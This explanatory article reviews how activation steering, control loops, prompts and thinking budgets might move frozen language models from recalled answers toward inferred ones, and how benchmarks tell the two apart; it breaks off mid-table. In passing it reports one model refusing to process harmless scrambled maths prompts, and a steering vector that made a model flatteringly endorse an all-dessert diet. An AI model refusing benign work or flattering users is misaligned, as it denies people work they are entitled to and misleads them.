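# Steering a language model from recall toward inference without changing its weights

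## Recall, inference and control of a frozen model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts the next piece of text well. After training, developers usually stop adjusting the weights, so every user's questions run through the same numbers. A model whose weights are fixed in this way is called frozen.

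Such a model can arrive at an answer by two routes. Recall means retrieving something that training stored in the weights. Inference means working the answer out from the premises or the problem at hand. (Engineers also say "inference" for the mere running of a model. That is a different sense, and "run time" is a clearer name for it.)

Suppose a model's training text contained many copies of a school problem about 3 boxes of 12 pencils, with the answer 36. If a user enters the same problem with 13 pencils in each box, recall gives 36 and inference gives 39. On the original problem both give 36, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used, and researchers need special tests to tell them apart.

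Retraining might correct a model's tendency to recall answers instead of inferring them. But it takes a lot of computing and can damage the model's fluency or its performance on unrelated tasks, as Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and steer the model's activations while it runs.

### From tokens to an answer

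A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from one token's vector to another's. Without attention, the vector at the end of the pencil problem would contain no information about the 3 or the 13. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector separately.

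Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running vector for each token is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

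After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, for instance the most likely. The program appends it to the text and runs all the layers again. Each run is called a forward pass.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much inference a model can do in one pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results of earlier steps. They argue that a fixed stack of layers cannot in general perform such a search when the number of steps has to grow with the problem. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps into the text, because each new forward pass can start from the steps already written. It hardly needs to do this for three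 times thirteen, but it does for a problem with forty steps. Developers train thinking models to write a long chain of such steps before they answer.

### The steering formula

Since layers only ever add to the residual stream, an experimenter can add something too. The standard recipe is

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation of a token at some layer, v is a steering vector with as many entries as h, and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. If activations were only two numbers long, h = (1, 4) and v = (2, −1) with α = 0.5 would give h' = (2, 3.5). Later layers carry on from h' as if an earlier layer had produced it. No weight changes, and setting α to 0 brings back the original model.

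The vector usually comes from the model's own activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model continued a different text. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

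A vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contained the same question twice, once with an answer that shows a behaviour and once with an answer that shows its opposite. They added their vector for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. With a multiplier of 2, the model praised a diet of nothing but dessert, and with −2 it declined to recommend one.

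The method relies on the observation that truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and many other properties correspond to roughly straight directions in the space of activations, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts. Moving an activation along one of these directions changes how strongly the property shows in the text. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong, Zhou and colleagues applied this to recall and inference. They computed a reasoning direction by subtracting the average activation on memory questions, such as the capital of the USA, from the average on reasoning questions, such as a sum with brackets.

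Such a vector is the same for every question, so it contains nothing specific to pencils, 13 or 39. If adding it changes the answer from 36 to 39, the model's weights did the multiplication, and the vector only changed which of the model's computations determined the answer.

The experimenter still has to choose a layer, a set of tokens and a strength. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas the method in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) intervenes only at the prompt's final token, at a single layer. Results are most sensitive to strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how next-token probabilities respond to the strength α, and finds a range in which off-target tokens become less likely while tokens of the target concept are still becoming more likely. Panickssery and colleagues found that much larger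 values degrade the text, according to both human readers and GPT-4's ratings. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that a fixed strength often does poorly across varied inputs, and that finding the best one has usually required a computationally intensive search over complete outputs.

A related formula removes a direction from the activation instead of adding one. It computes h' = h − v̂(v̂·h), where v̂ is v rescaled to length one, so the result has no component along v.

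### Three contrasts under one name

Researchers use "recall versus inference", or words close to it, for at least three different contrasts.

The pencil problem illustrates the difference between brittle and robust answers. Hong and colleagues treat memorization as a failure to carry over from a familiar problem to systematically altered versions of it, and they place reasoning at the other end of a single scale. Many tasks fall in between. When they compared activations, two sets of coding problems landed near the boundary between memory questions and reasoning questions, which fits the common view that programming draws on both. Nwadike and colleagues add a category between word-for-word memorization and reasoning. They call it comprehension, meaning learned associations that survive a paraphrase. A model that has seen ten thousand problems like the pencil one may solve the next by completing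 a familiar pattern. On their account, then, an answer of 39 is evidence against word-for-word recall but does not prove that the model searched for the solution.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) studies a different contrast, between recalling stored knowledge and copying from the prompt, which involves no inference. It uses models of one to two billion weights. One question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the prompt includes a false statement that it is in the Americas. The model either recalls the correct answer, Antarctica, or copies the false one.

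Then there is plausible content against logical form. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, gave models syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked only whether the conclusion follows. They crossed validity with plausibility:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
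| **Valid** | All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits | All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions |
| **Invalid** | All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; so all edible fruits are fruits | All apples are institutions; all vegetations are institutions; so all apples are vegetations |

Arguments are easiest to misjudge when a valid one has an absurd conclusion or an invalid one has a true conclusion. People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, and language models show the same bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds a likely reason inside the models. Their vectors for "valid" and "plausible" are similar, and the bias is strongest in the models where the two vectors are most similar.

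The three contrasts need not coincide. A model that answers "Americas" has followed the prompt without inferring anything, and so has one that answers 13 to the pencil problem. Recall works better in the Elkhorn Ridge example, where the prompt is false, and worse in the pencil problem, where only the prompt matters. The syllogisms may have no stored answer to retrieve, since the interference comes from general beliefs about fruit. The contrasts do overlap in the pencil problem, where a model has to use the 13 in the text instead of the remembered 12 and then multiply to get 39.

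The steering vectors, each a difference between activations on two sets of prompts, differ accordingly. Hong and colleagues subtract memory questions from reasoning questions. Farahani and colleagues subtract prompts whose added sentence is relevant to the question from prompts where it is irrelevant. Valentino and colleagues subtract cases the model judged wrongly from cases it judged correctly. The three vectors need not point the same way, and a positive α pushes away from memory in Hong and colleagues' work but toward it in Farahani and colleagues' work. Success with one contrast is therefore weak evidence about another.

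### The parts of a control loop

Control engineers have a standard description for any system that holds a quantity near a desired level, and it applies fairly directly to a frozen model.

| Part | In a heated house | Around a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| System being controlled | The house | The model, together with the text so far |
| Sensor | Thermometer | A probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations), a projection onto a direction, or a check on the written answer |
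| Controller | Thermostat, which compares the reading with a chosen temperature | A rule that turns the measurement into a decision, such as a gate, which settles for each input or token whether and how to steer |
| Actuator | Boiler | A prompt, a decoding rule or an added vector |

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, formalize the mapping for conversations. Each turn is a time step, the state is the text, the control input is a prompt or a steering intervention, and a readout function converts the text into a measured value, such as its length. An output value is reachable from a given starting prompt if some sequence of inputs produces it, and a model is controllable over a set of values if every starting prompt can reach all of them. Mostly using prompts as the input, they found that current models are seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. So a better controller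 will not help if no available prompt or vector can bring a model to 39.

Open-loop control applies a preset push, while closed-loop control measures the result and adjusts the push. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it heats for two hours whether the house is freezing or stuffy. Ordinary steering with a fixed α is also open-loop. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that a constant setting often harms the task in robot models because it does not adapt as the scene changes. Its method computes an error, the target value minus the measured one, and varies the push with that error. To make a robot lift its arm higher, for example, the target is twice the starting height.

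Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, close the loop on a language model. Their sensor projects each token's activation onto a direction for the wanted behaviour. The controller subtracts that reading from a chosen target level, the setpoint, and combines the current error with a running average of recent errors to get a probability of steering. The intervention is

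h' = h + m·α·v

where the gate m is 1 or 0. The formula separates when to steer, which is m, from how hard, which is α. Their tests concerned behaviours such as toxicity. A version for the pencil problem would need a sensor that registers recall, and even then the loop would regulate only the sensor's reading. A projection can sit exactly at its setpoint while the model writes 36.

Much work on gates falls between the two kinds. Valentino and colleagues compare the activation for a new syllogism with stored examples and use the result to choose the sign of α. Engineers call this feedforward control because it measures the input before acting and doesn't check the outcome.

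Papers use these terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues argue that ordinary vector addition is already a feedback controller, of the simple "proportional" type whose push grows with the error. In their derivation, the error is the gap between average activations on two training datasets, followed from layer to layer. An experimenter computes this gap before any user asks a question, so the push does not depend on the question, and the steering is still open-loop by the definition above.

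### What counts as leaving the weights alone

Turner and colleagues sort the ways of influencing a trained model by whether they act on the weights, the decoding step, the prompt, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, or activations deeper in the model. Prompts, decoding rules, activation additions and gates leave the weights unchanged. A decoding rule can choose the likeliest token, but it can also change the scores that the model assigns to candidate tokens before it emits one, as the method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) does.

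Prompting is more similar to vector addition than it looks, because it also works by changing activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the two and found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others barely, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally on every token. They then trained small add-on models to estimate the right strength for each token from its activation, without training the language model itself.

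Vectors found by gradient descent are the borderline case. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model's weights, adjusts numbers step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. An experimenter can freeze every weight and use it to adjust only the vector v. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work that does this and distinguish their own method from it because they obtain v by subtraction.

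Adding the same vector v to every token at one layer gives the same outputs as a model with slightly different parameters. The vector acts as a bias term, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input, and many networks have bias terms among their trained parameters. Turner and colleagues call their own vectors "virtual bias terms", and Elhage and colleagues note that biases can always be folded into the weights. The formula therefore cannot show whether a vector steers the frozen model or in effect changes it. That depends on where the vector's numbers came from. A difference of averages summarizes activations that the frozen model already produced, and it adds little information beyond the choice of examples. A vector that gradient descent has fitted to thousands of pencil problems may add information that the frozen model never had.

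## How to tell recall from inference

A control loop needs a measure of whether the model is recalling or inferring. Showing that steering moved the model from one to the other requires a test that does not depend on that measure, and the model's written answers can provide one. In the pencil problem, a model that writes the old answer, 36, shows that it used recall. Most behavioural tests build on this idea. They differ in what else they change along with the familiar numbers or wording, and that usually determines how strong the evidence is.

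### New numbers in an old problem

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school maths problems, which may well be in the training data of the models it tests. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range of allowed values, and added conditions, such as requiring a division to come out whole. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems whose answers follow from the template. They tested 25 models on these problems, mostly open ones with 2 to 27 billion weights, and showed each model eight worked examples before every question.

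Gemma 2 9B, an open model, fell from 87% on the 100 originals to 79.1% on the new versions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model, fell from 96% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Most models stayed near their original score when only the names changed, but their scores fell further when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

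The size of these drops is disputed. The original score rests on only 100 questions, so a result of 87 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and more than half of the 25 models moved by less than 6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested for significance. Ivanova and colleagues, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), argued for a test that treats both scores as noisy samples. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in their appendix that their results are not significant under those assumptions, which they do not accept.

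Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. A model tends to get the 50 versions of one problem right or wrong together, so 5,000 questions carry much less information than 5,000 independent ones would. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four alternative formats for the worked examples, two in plain language and two in Python code. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the old ones, and controlling for number size removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection and found that Gemma 2 9B adds numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But they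 tested bare sums, and a model that is reliable on those can still make arithmetic mistakes within a word problem.

So a score may drop after a number change because the model can no longer rely on memory or because the arithmetic is harder, as Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. Looking at which wrong answer the model gives can help tell these apart. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) starts with problems that a model already solves without writing out any reasoning. It makes two versions of each, one with a single number changed and one reworded to keep the same answer. A model that relies on memory may still give the old answer after the number changes. In the pencil problem, the old answer is 36, while an arithmetic slip might give 38. A plain accuracy score counts both as the same mistake.

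Harder problems seem to produce larger drops in accuracy. MATH-Perturb, a 2025 test, alters competition problems. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) reports that every model lost accuracy on it, most of all when the changes restructured the problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a numerical test from the same year with drops of up to 51.55%. It also cites retests on uncontaminated problems that attribute only part of the loss to memorization.

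### Extra sentences and scrambled text

Another kind of test adds an irrelevant detail to an otherwise unchanged problem. In one example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, from 80.7% to 18%.

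Subtracting the kiwis may not be a failure to reason, since a reader might assume they were mentioned for a purpose. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this. The original questions were never released, so the paper used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6 and found almost the same drop. GPT-5.5 then sorted the added clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested the same 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its result changed because the questions were different, not because the model had improved. The filter may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore, and 117 questions could be too few to detect a small effect. Still, I would not read the original drop as a measure of recall.

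The effect persists on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to a graduate economics exam without changing the problems or their verified answers, and accuracy fell by about 12 points whether or not the model used a reasoning mode. Models without that mode tended to settle on one wrong answer, while models with it varied among several. The test shows that accuracy depends on wording, but it is less clear whether the lost points had come from recall, because picking out the relevant facts is part of working a problem out.

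Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without changing any number or logical step. They applied 13 reversible transformations, such as reversing the word order or writing the problem in a zigzag on a grid, and the prompt explained how to undo each one that needed explaining. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% and 47% for two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to process the scrambled prompts.

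A model that relies on a problem's familiar appearance should fail this test, but so should one that cannot unscramble text. Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked across the grid in rows and 65% when it snaked down in columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference comes from unscrambling the text.

### Unfamiliar rules

A counterfactual test keeps a familiar task and changes one of its rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. They rewrote GSM8K problems with longer numbers, decimals or base-2 notation, and accuracy fell from 82% to 25.6%. But base-2 arithmetic is harder as well as rarer, so the drop reflects both difficulty and unfamiliarity.

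In a task on book titles, OLMo 2 had to capitalize each title either normally or by an unusual rule about the first letter of the last word. When it answered directly, it got 87.5% right under the normal rule and 47.8% under the unusual one. When it wrote out its steps, it got 26.7% right under the normal rule and 53.1% under the unusual one. A well-known title is easy to retrieve whole, and working through it step by step gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Steering a model away from recall is therefore likely to make it miss some answers it could have recalled.

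Replacing the symbols in a puzzle partly avoids the difficulty problem, because the structure stays the same. *A2RBench* (2026) does this with abstract puzzles, and GPT-5-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did worse when the symbols were unfamiliar. The three models solved only 28% to 37% of the benchmark overall.

In a variant for multiple-choice questions, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option with "none of the above" (*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*). A model that works out the answer should notice that the correct option is missing, whereas one that picks the most familiar option will choose a wrong one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy dropped sharply across the models they tested. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop.

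Other questions have no stored answer. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles from linguistics olympiads. One gives a few sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language that is rare or absent in training data. "Ofi'at kowi'ã lhiyohli" means that the dog chases the cat, "Kowi'at ofi'ã lhiyohli" means that the cat chases the dog, and "Ofi'at shoha" means that the dog stinks. A solver can infer that "the cat stinks" is "Kowi'at shoha". A correct translation is good evidence of inference, though knowing how other languages mark subjects and objects surely helps. Because the model has little Chickasaw to recall, a wrong translation is poor evidence that it relied on recall.

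### Memorization one token at a time

Behavioural tests assess whole answers, but a chain of thought can mix recalled and inferred steps, so Li and colleagues score each token. They chose OLMo 2 because its developers published the training text, which lets anyone count how often a phrase occurs in it.

For each token that the model writes, Li and colleagues take the 20 likeliest candidates, x₁ to x₂₀. They also take w, the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training text followed by the token the model actually wrote. Their local memorization score is

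local score = ρ( P(xᵢ | context), f(w, xᵢ) )

where P is the model's probability for a candidate, f is how often that candidate follows w in the training text, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings. A score of 1 means that the model ranks the candidates exactly as their frequencies do. Two further scores replace f with counts of how often a candidate occurs together with influential words in the prompt (long-range) or in the model's own earlier output (mid-range). In one example the model had to count a fruit in a list and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5" times. The local score of that 5 was 0.81, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

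For each task, the researchers sampled 200 right and 200 wrong answers and used a separate model that grades reasoning steps to find the first faulty step in each wrong answer. Correct steps had higher memorization scores than wrong ones on common problems, but lower scores on the rare versions. Habits learned in training help when a problem resembles the training data and mislead the model when it doesn't. So a high memorization score does not by itself mean that the model is about to make a mistake, and a loop that suppressed recall everywhere would lose correct answers to common questions.

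In their abstract, Li and colleagues attribute up to 67% of wrong tokens to local memorization. They measured how often the local score was the highest of the three. One of the three has to be highest, so chance alone would give about a third. The share was 67% on ordinary GSM8K problems and 47% on the rare versions. A deeper problem with the score is that true statements are often frequent ones. The training text probably has "36" after "3 × 12 =" far more often than "35", so a model that really multiplied would also score high.

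The score is a weak detector, though better than guessing. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token. Computing the score also requires the full training text, which the developers of most models do not release.

### Looking for two processes inside the network

If recall and inference used different parts of the network, a loop could read or steer one of them separately. Researchers test whether they do by disabling parts of the network and seeing which ability gets worse.

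Fartale and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They picked out the layers, attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) and MLP neurons that responded differently to the two sets. Then they set those components to zero or replaced their values.

| Disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
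|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

Two separable processes would produce this pattern, and the random control is a strength, but the evidence is thin. With 30 questions of each kind, a loss of 15 points is four or five questions. The abstract reports the pattern across three model families, but the experiments described use only Qwen2.5-7B. The abstract also places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but the layers that consistently specialized in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18.

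The questions are also a problem. One recall question asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning question gives the premises that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model can answer this by recalling that Paris is in Europe, without using the premises.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers and measured how much performance dropped, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Some of their results fit the same pattern. On a task of looking up the value for a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered Llama's score by up to 80 points, while removing a later one barely changed it. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points without certain middle or deep layers, such as 23 or 35. But it also depended heavily on layer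 6, and Llama's GSM8K score fell most when shallow and middle layers were removed.

One experiment removed layers from a model and tested it on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. When researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, only the earliest layers mattered. When they let the model write out its answer, the middle and deep layers mattered too. The questions were the same, so a map of where knowledge or reasoning sits depends partly on how the experimenter reads the answer. Writing out an answer also takes many forward passes, and a missing layer can do harm in each of them.

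Wang and colleagues looked for internal patterns that accompany tasks relying on knowledge or on reasoning. They disabled no part of the model and claim only associations. One pattern, the share of near-zero activations in the lower layers of Qwen2.5-7B, at first seemed to rank 24 benchmarks in a consistent order. Most of that order disappeared when they ended every prompt with the same word, "Answer:", so the pattern had mostly reflected how each prompt ended. Knowledge and reasoning tasks did not differ significantly on this measure with or without the added word.

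Another association held up better. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, a probe could read the correct option from the activations before the model answered, far more reliably on two knowledge benchmarks than on two reasoning ones. Swapping the prompt templates between the tasks did not close the gap. This fits the idea that recalled answers are ready early and inferred ones are not, although the wrong options in reasoning questions also tend to look more like the right one. (Probes for a reasoning direction have similar confounds.)

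These studies make partial specialization plausible in small open models. None of them shows that adding a vector at a "reasoning layer" would make a model reason. Disabling a part shows that the model needs it, but not that strengthening it would help.

### Why a higher score is not enough

Most questions need both recall and inference. A science question may require remembering a law and then applying it in several steps, so Wang and colleagues label tasks only by which process dominates. Even in the pencil problem, a model has to know that "boxes of 13" calls for multiplication, and it may remember that 3 × 13 is 39. Training can also strengthen both processes. *GSM-Plus-BN* describes an experiment on logic puzzles in which models memorized their training puzzles and also got better at new ones.

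A better score can come from better recall, better inference, or neither. Wang and colleagues found that prompting models to work step by step raised reasoning scores in 14 of 16 models, which looks like a shift toward inference, but it also raised knowledge scores in nine. When they removed the correct option, many models still lost a lot of accuracy with or without the step-by-step prompt, including Llama 3.1 on maths questions. Scores also depend on how much work a model does before answering. On a subset of *A2RBench*, GPT-5 solved 38% of the puzzles and the newer GPT-5.4 only 23%. *A2RBench* attributes the gap more to reasoning budget and solution strategy than to ability.

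For models that write out their steps, Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that should affect the result and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model's written work says 3 × 13, and it still answers 39 after someone edits that line to 3 × 14, the answer probably didn't come from the written work. This tests only whether the answer depends on the steps, so someone has to check separately whether the steps are correct.

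### A minimum test for a steering claim

Suppose adding a vector to a model raises its GSM8K score by five points. I would want to see four things before calling this a shift from recall to inference.

One test uses a matched pair of tasks, with recall and reasoning questions of similar length and wording built from the same kind of facts. The facts in the reasoning questions should be invented so that the model can't answer from memory. If the steering vector raises both scores equally, it has made the model better at answering questions in general. If recall falls a little while reasoning rises, that is consistent with a real shift toward inference, and the report should include both changes.

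The claim should also hold on a reworded set, with some problems paraphrased and others given new numbers of about the same size. The experimenter should choose the steering layer and strength on other problems. Higher accuracy alone is not enough, and the number of stale answers, the 36s, should also fall. The statistics must treat versions of one template as related, for the reasons Długosz and colleagues give.

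Another control compares the steering vector with several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer, to the same tokens, with the same strength. Almost any disturbance might make a model stop giving a memorized answer, and some of the new answers will be right by luck. If the random vectors remove as many 36s as the steering vector does, the effect is no evidence that the steering vector's direction is related to reasoning. Fartale and colleagues ran the equivalent control for disabled components, and their result would be much weaker evidence without it.

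The last check is fluency, because strong steering damages text, and a model that writes nonsense also stops reciting stored answers. Human readers or a second model can rate the output, but it is easier to measure the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. Refusals, unfinished answers and answers without a readable number need separate counts. Without a count of refusals, Claude's 52% loss on scrambled problems would look like a collapse in reasoning.

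## Prompts and extra thinking time

The simplest controls act on text and need no access to a model's activations. A user can ask for step-by-step reasoning, turn thinking on, limit how long it lasts, or tell the model to ignore something it knows. A control loop could adjust any of these, but most people use them without feedback, with one setting for every question.

### What a written step changes

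Suppose the first token a model writes has to be its answer to the pencil problem, with 13 pencils in each box. It then has to do all its computation in a single pass through its layers. The familiar wording favours 36 and the 13 in the text favours 39, so the two answers compete for that first token.

Now suppose the model first writes "There are 3 boxes with 13 pencils each, so 3 × 13 =". Each of those tokens becomes input to the next forward pass, so the model can build on what it has already written. The text just before the equals sign is "3 × 13", which is rarely followed by 36 in the training data, and the model may well recall 39 from a multiplication table. If it does, writing out the steps has replaced one question whose stored answer is misleading with several smaller ones whose stored answers are correct.

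If r stands for the reasoning text, the chance of a right answer is a sum over all the texts the model might write:

P(39 | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(39 | question, r)

Suppose 80% of the reasoning texts copy the 13 correctly and then lead to 39 with probability 0.95, while the other 20% revert to the familiar 12 and lead to 39 with probability 0.02. The overall probability of 39 is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 76%. About 20 of the remaining 24 percentage points come from texts with the wrong number at the start. So recall can still determine the answer when a model writes out its reasoning, by shaping the reasoning text.

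### Requests, switches and budgets

Asking a model to write out its reasoning steps is called chain-of-thought prompting. Its shortest form adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Developers also train some newer models to write out their reasoning when a control token or system instruction turns thinking on, and to answer directly when it is off. Both modes use the same weights, so researchers can compare thinking with direct answers in a single model.

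*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes three kinds of budget for setting how much a model thinks. OpenAI's models accept an effort level, such as low or high. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a target number of thinking tokens. For open models without these settings, an experimenter can use budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop thinking.

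Budget forcing can also cut thinking short. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ended the reasoning of a small Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion weights) 512 tokens before its limit so that it always had room to answer. Its average score on two maths benchmarks rose from 44% to 54%. Small thinking models often repeat themselves until the tokens run out, so a higher score after a budget change may only mean that the model finished more answers.

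### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

Riddles are a good test for recall because the internet is full of them and their solutions. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the plain reading works without a trick. They built 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking off.

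The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while a hundred human participants got 50.5% and 80.5%. The phrase "How is this possible?" prompts readers to look for a trick, but it misled the humans much less often than the models.

Memorization seems to explain at least part of the models' errors. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word, and some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. A model that had memorized a riddle better was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version.

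Thinking does not reliably prevent this. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested simplified versions of well-known puzzles, and even thinking models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a case in which thinking led to a wrong answer. The puzzle was Fibonacci's problem about a pair of rabbits that multiply each month, except that this pair was permanently infertile. A model without thinking answered correctly that the number of rabbits stays the same. A thinking model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the pair as temporarily infertile and produced the usual Fibonacci growth. In terms of the formula above, its reasoning text had reverted to the familiar problem, and its answer followed from that text.

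The evidence on whether it helps to warn a model that a puzzle has changed is indirect. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions. The researchers sorted the errors into types and wrote structured prompts to counter them. These prompts reliably improved the results, but the models still did worse on the altered versions than on the originals.

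A bare warning would give the model less information than a prompt that says what to check. Using one also assumes that the prompt writer knows the puzzle has changed. In a control loop, a sensor would have to detect the change first.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A more direct instruction tells the model not to use certain knowledge. Researchers have tested this mostly with dates, because they want to know whether a model can predict events that it has already read about. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models without thinking (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B) to act as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. They used three sets of questions:

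| Question set | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (675 questions) | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
| Word meanings (303) | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| Indirect consequences (689) | In which year were the Tokyo Olympics held, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

The answer to the last question is 2020, because a model that knew nothing of COVID-19 would expect the Games to take place on schedule. The models could mostly withhold a fact when asked for it, but they rarely withheld its consequences.

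Thinking models did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48%, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3 under the same instruction. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" for the other models often made their results worse. They compared it with a request to restate the cutoff in one sentence before answering, and with a further request to recall relevant facts along with their years. The table gives the share of indirect questions for which the model chose the answer that fits the cutoff.

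| Added to the cutoff instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
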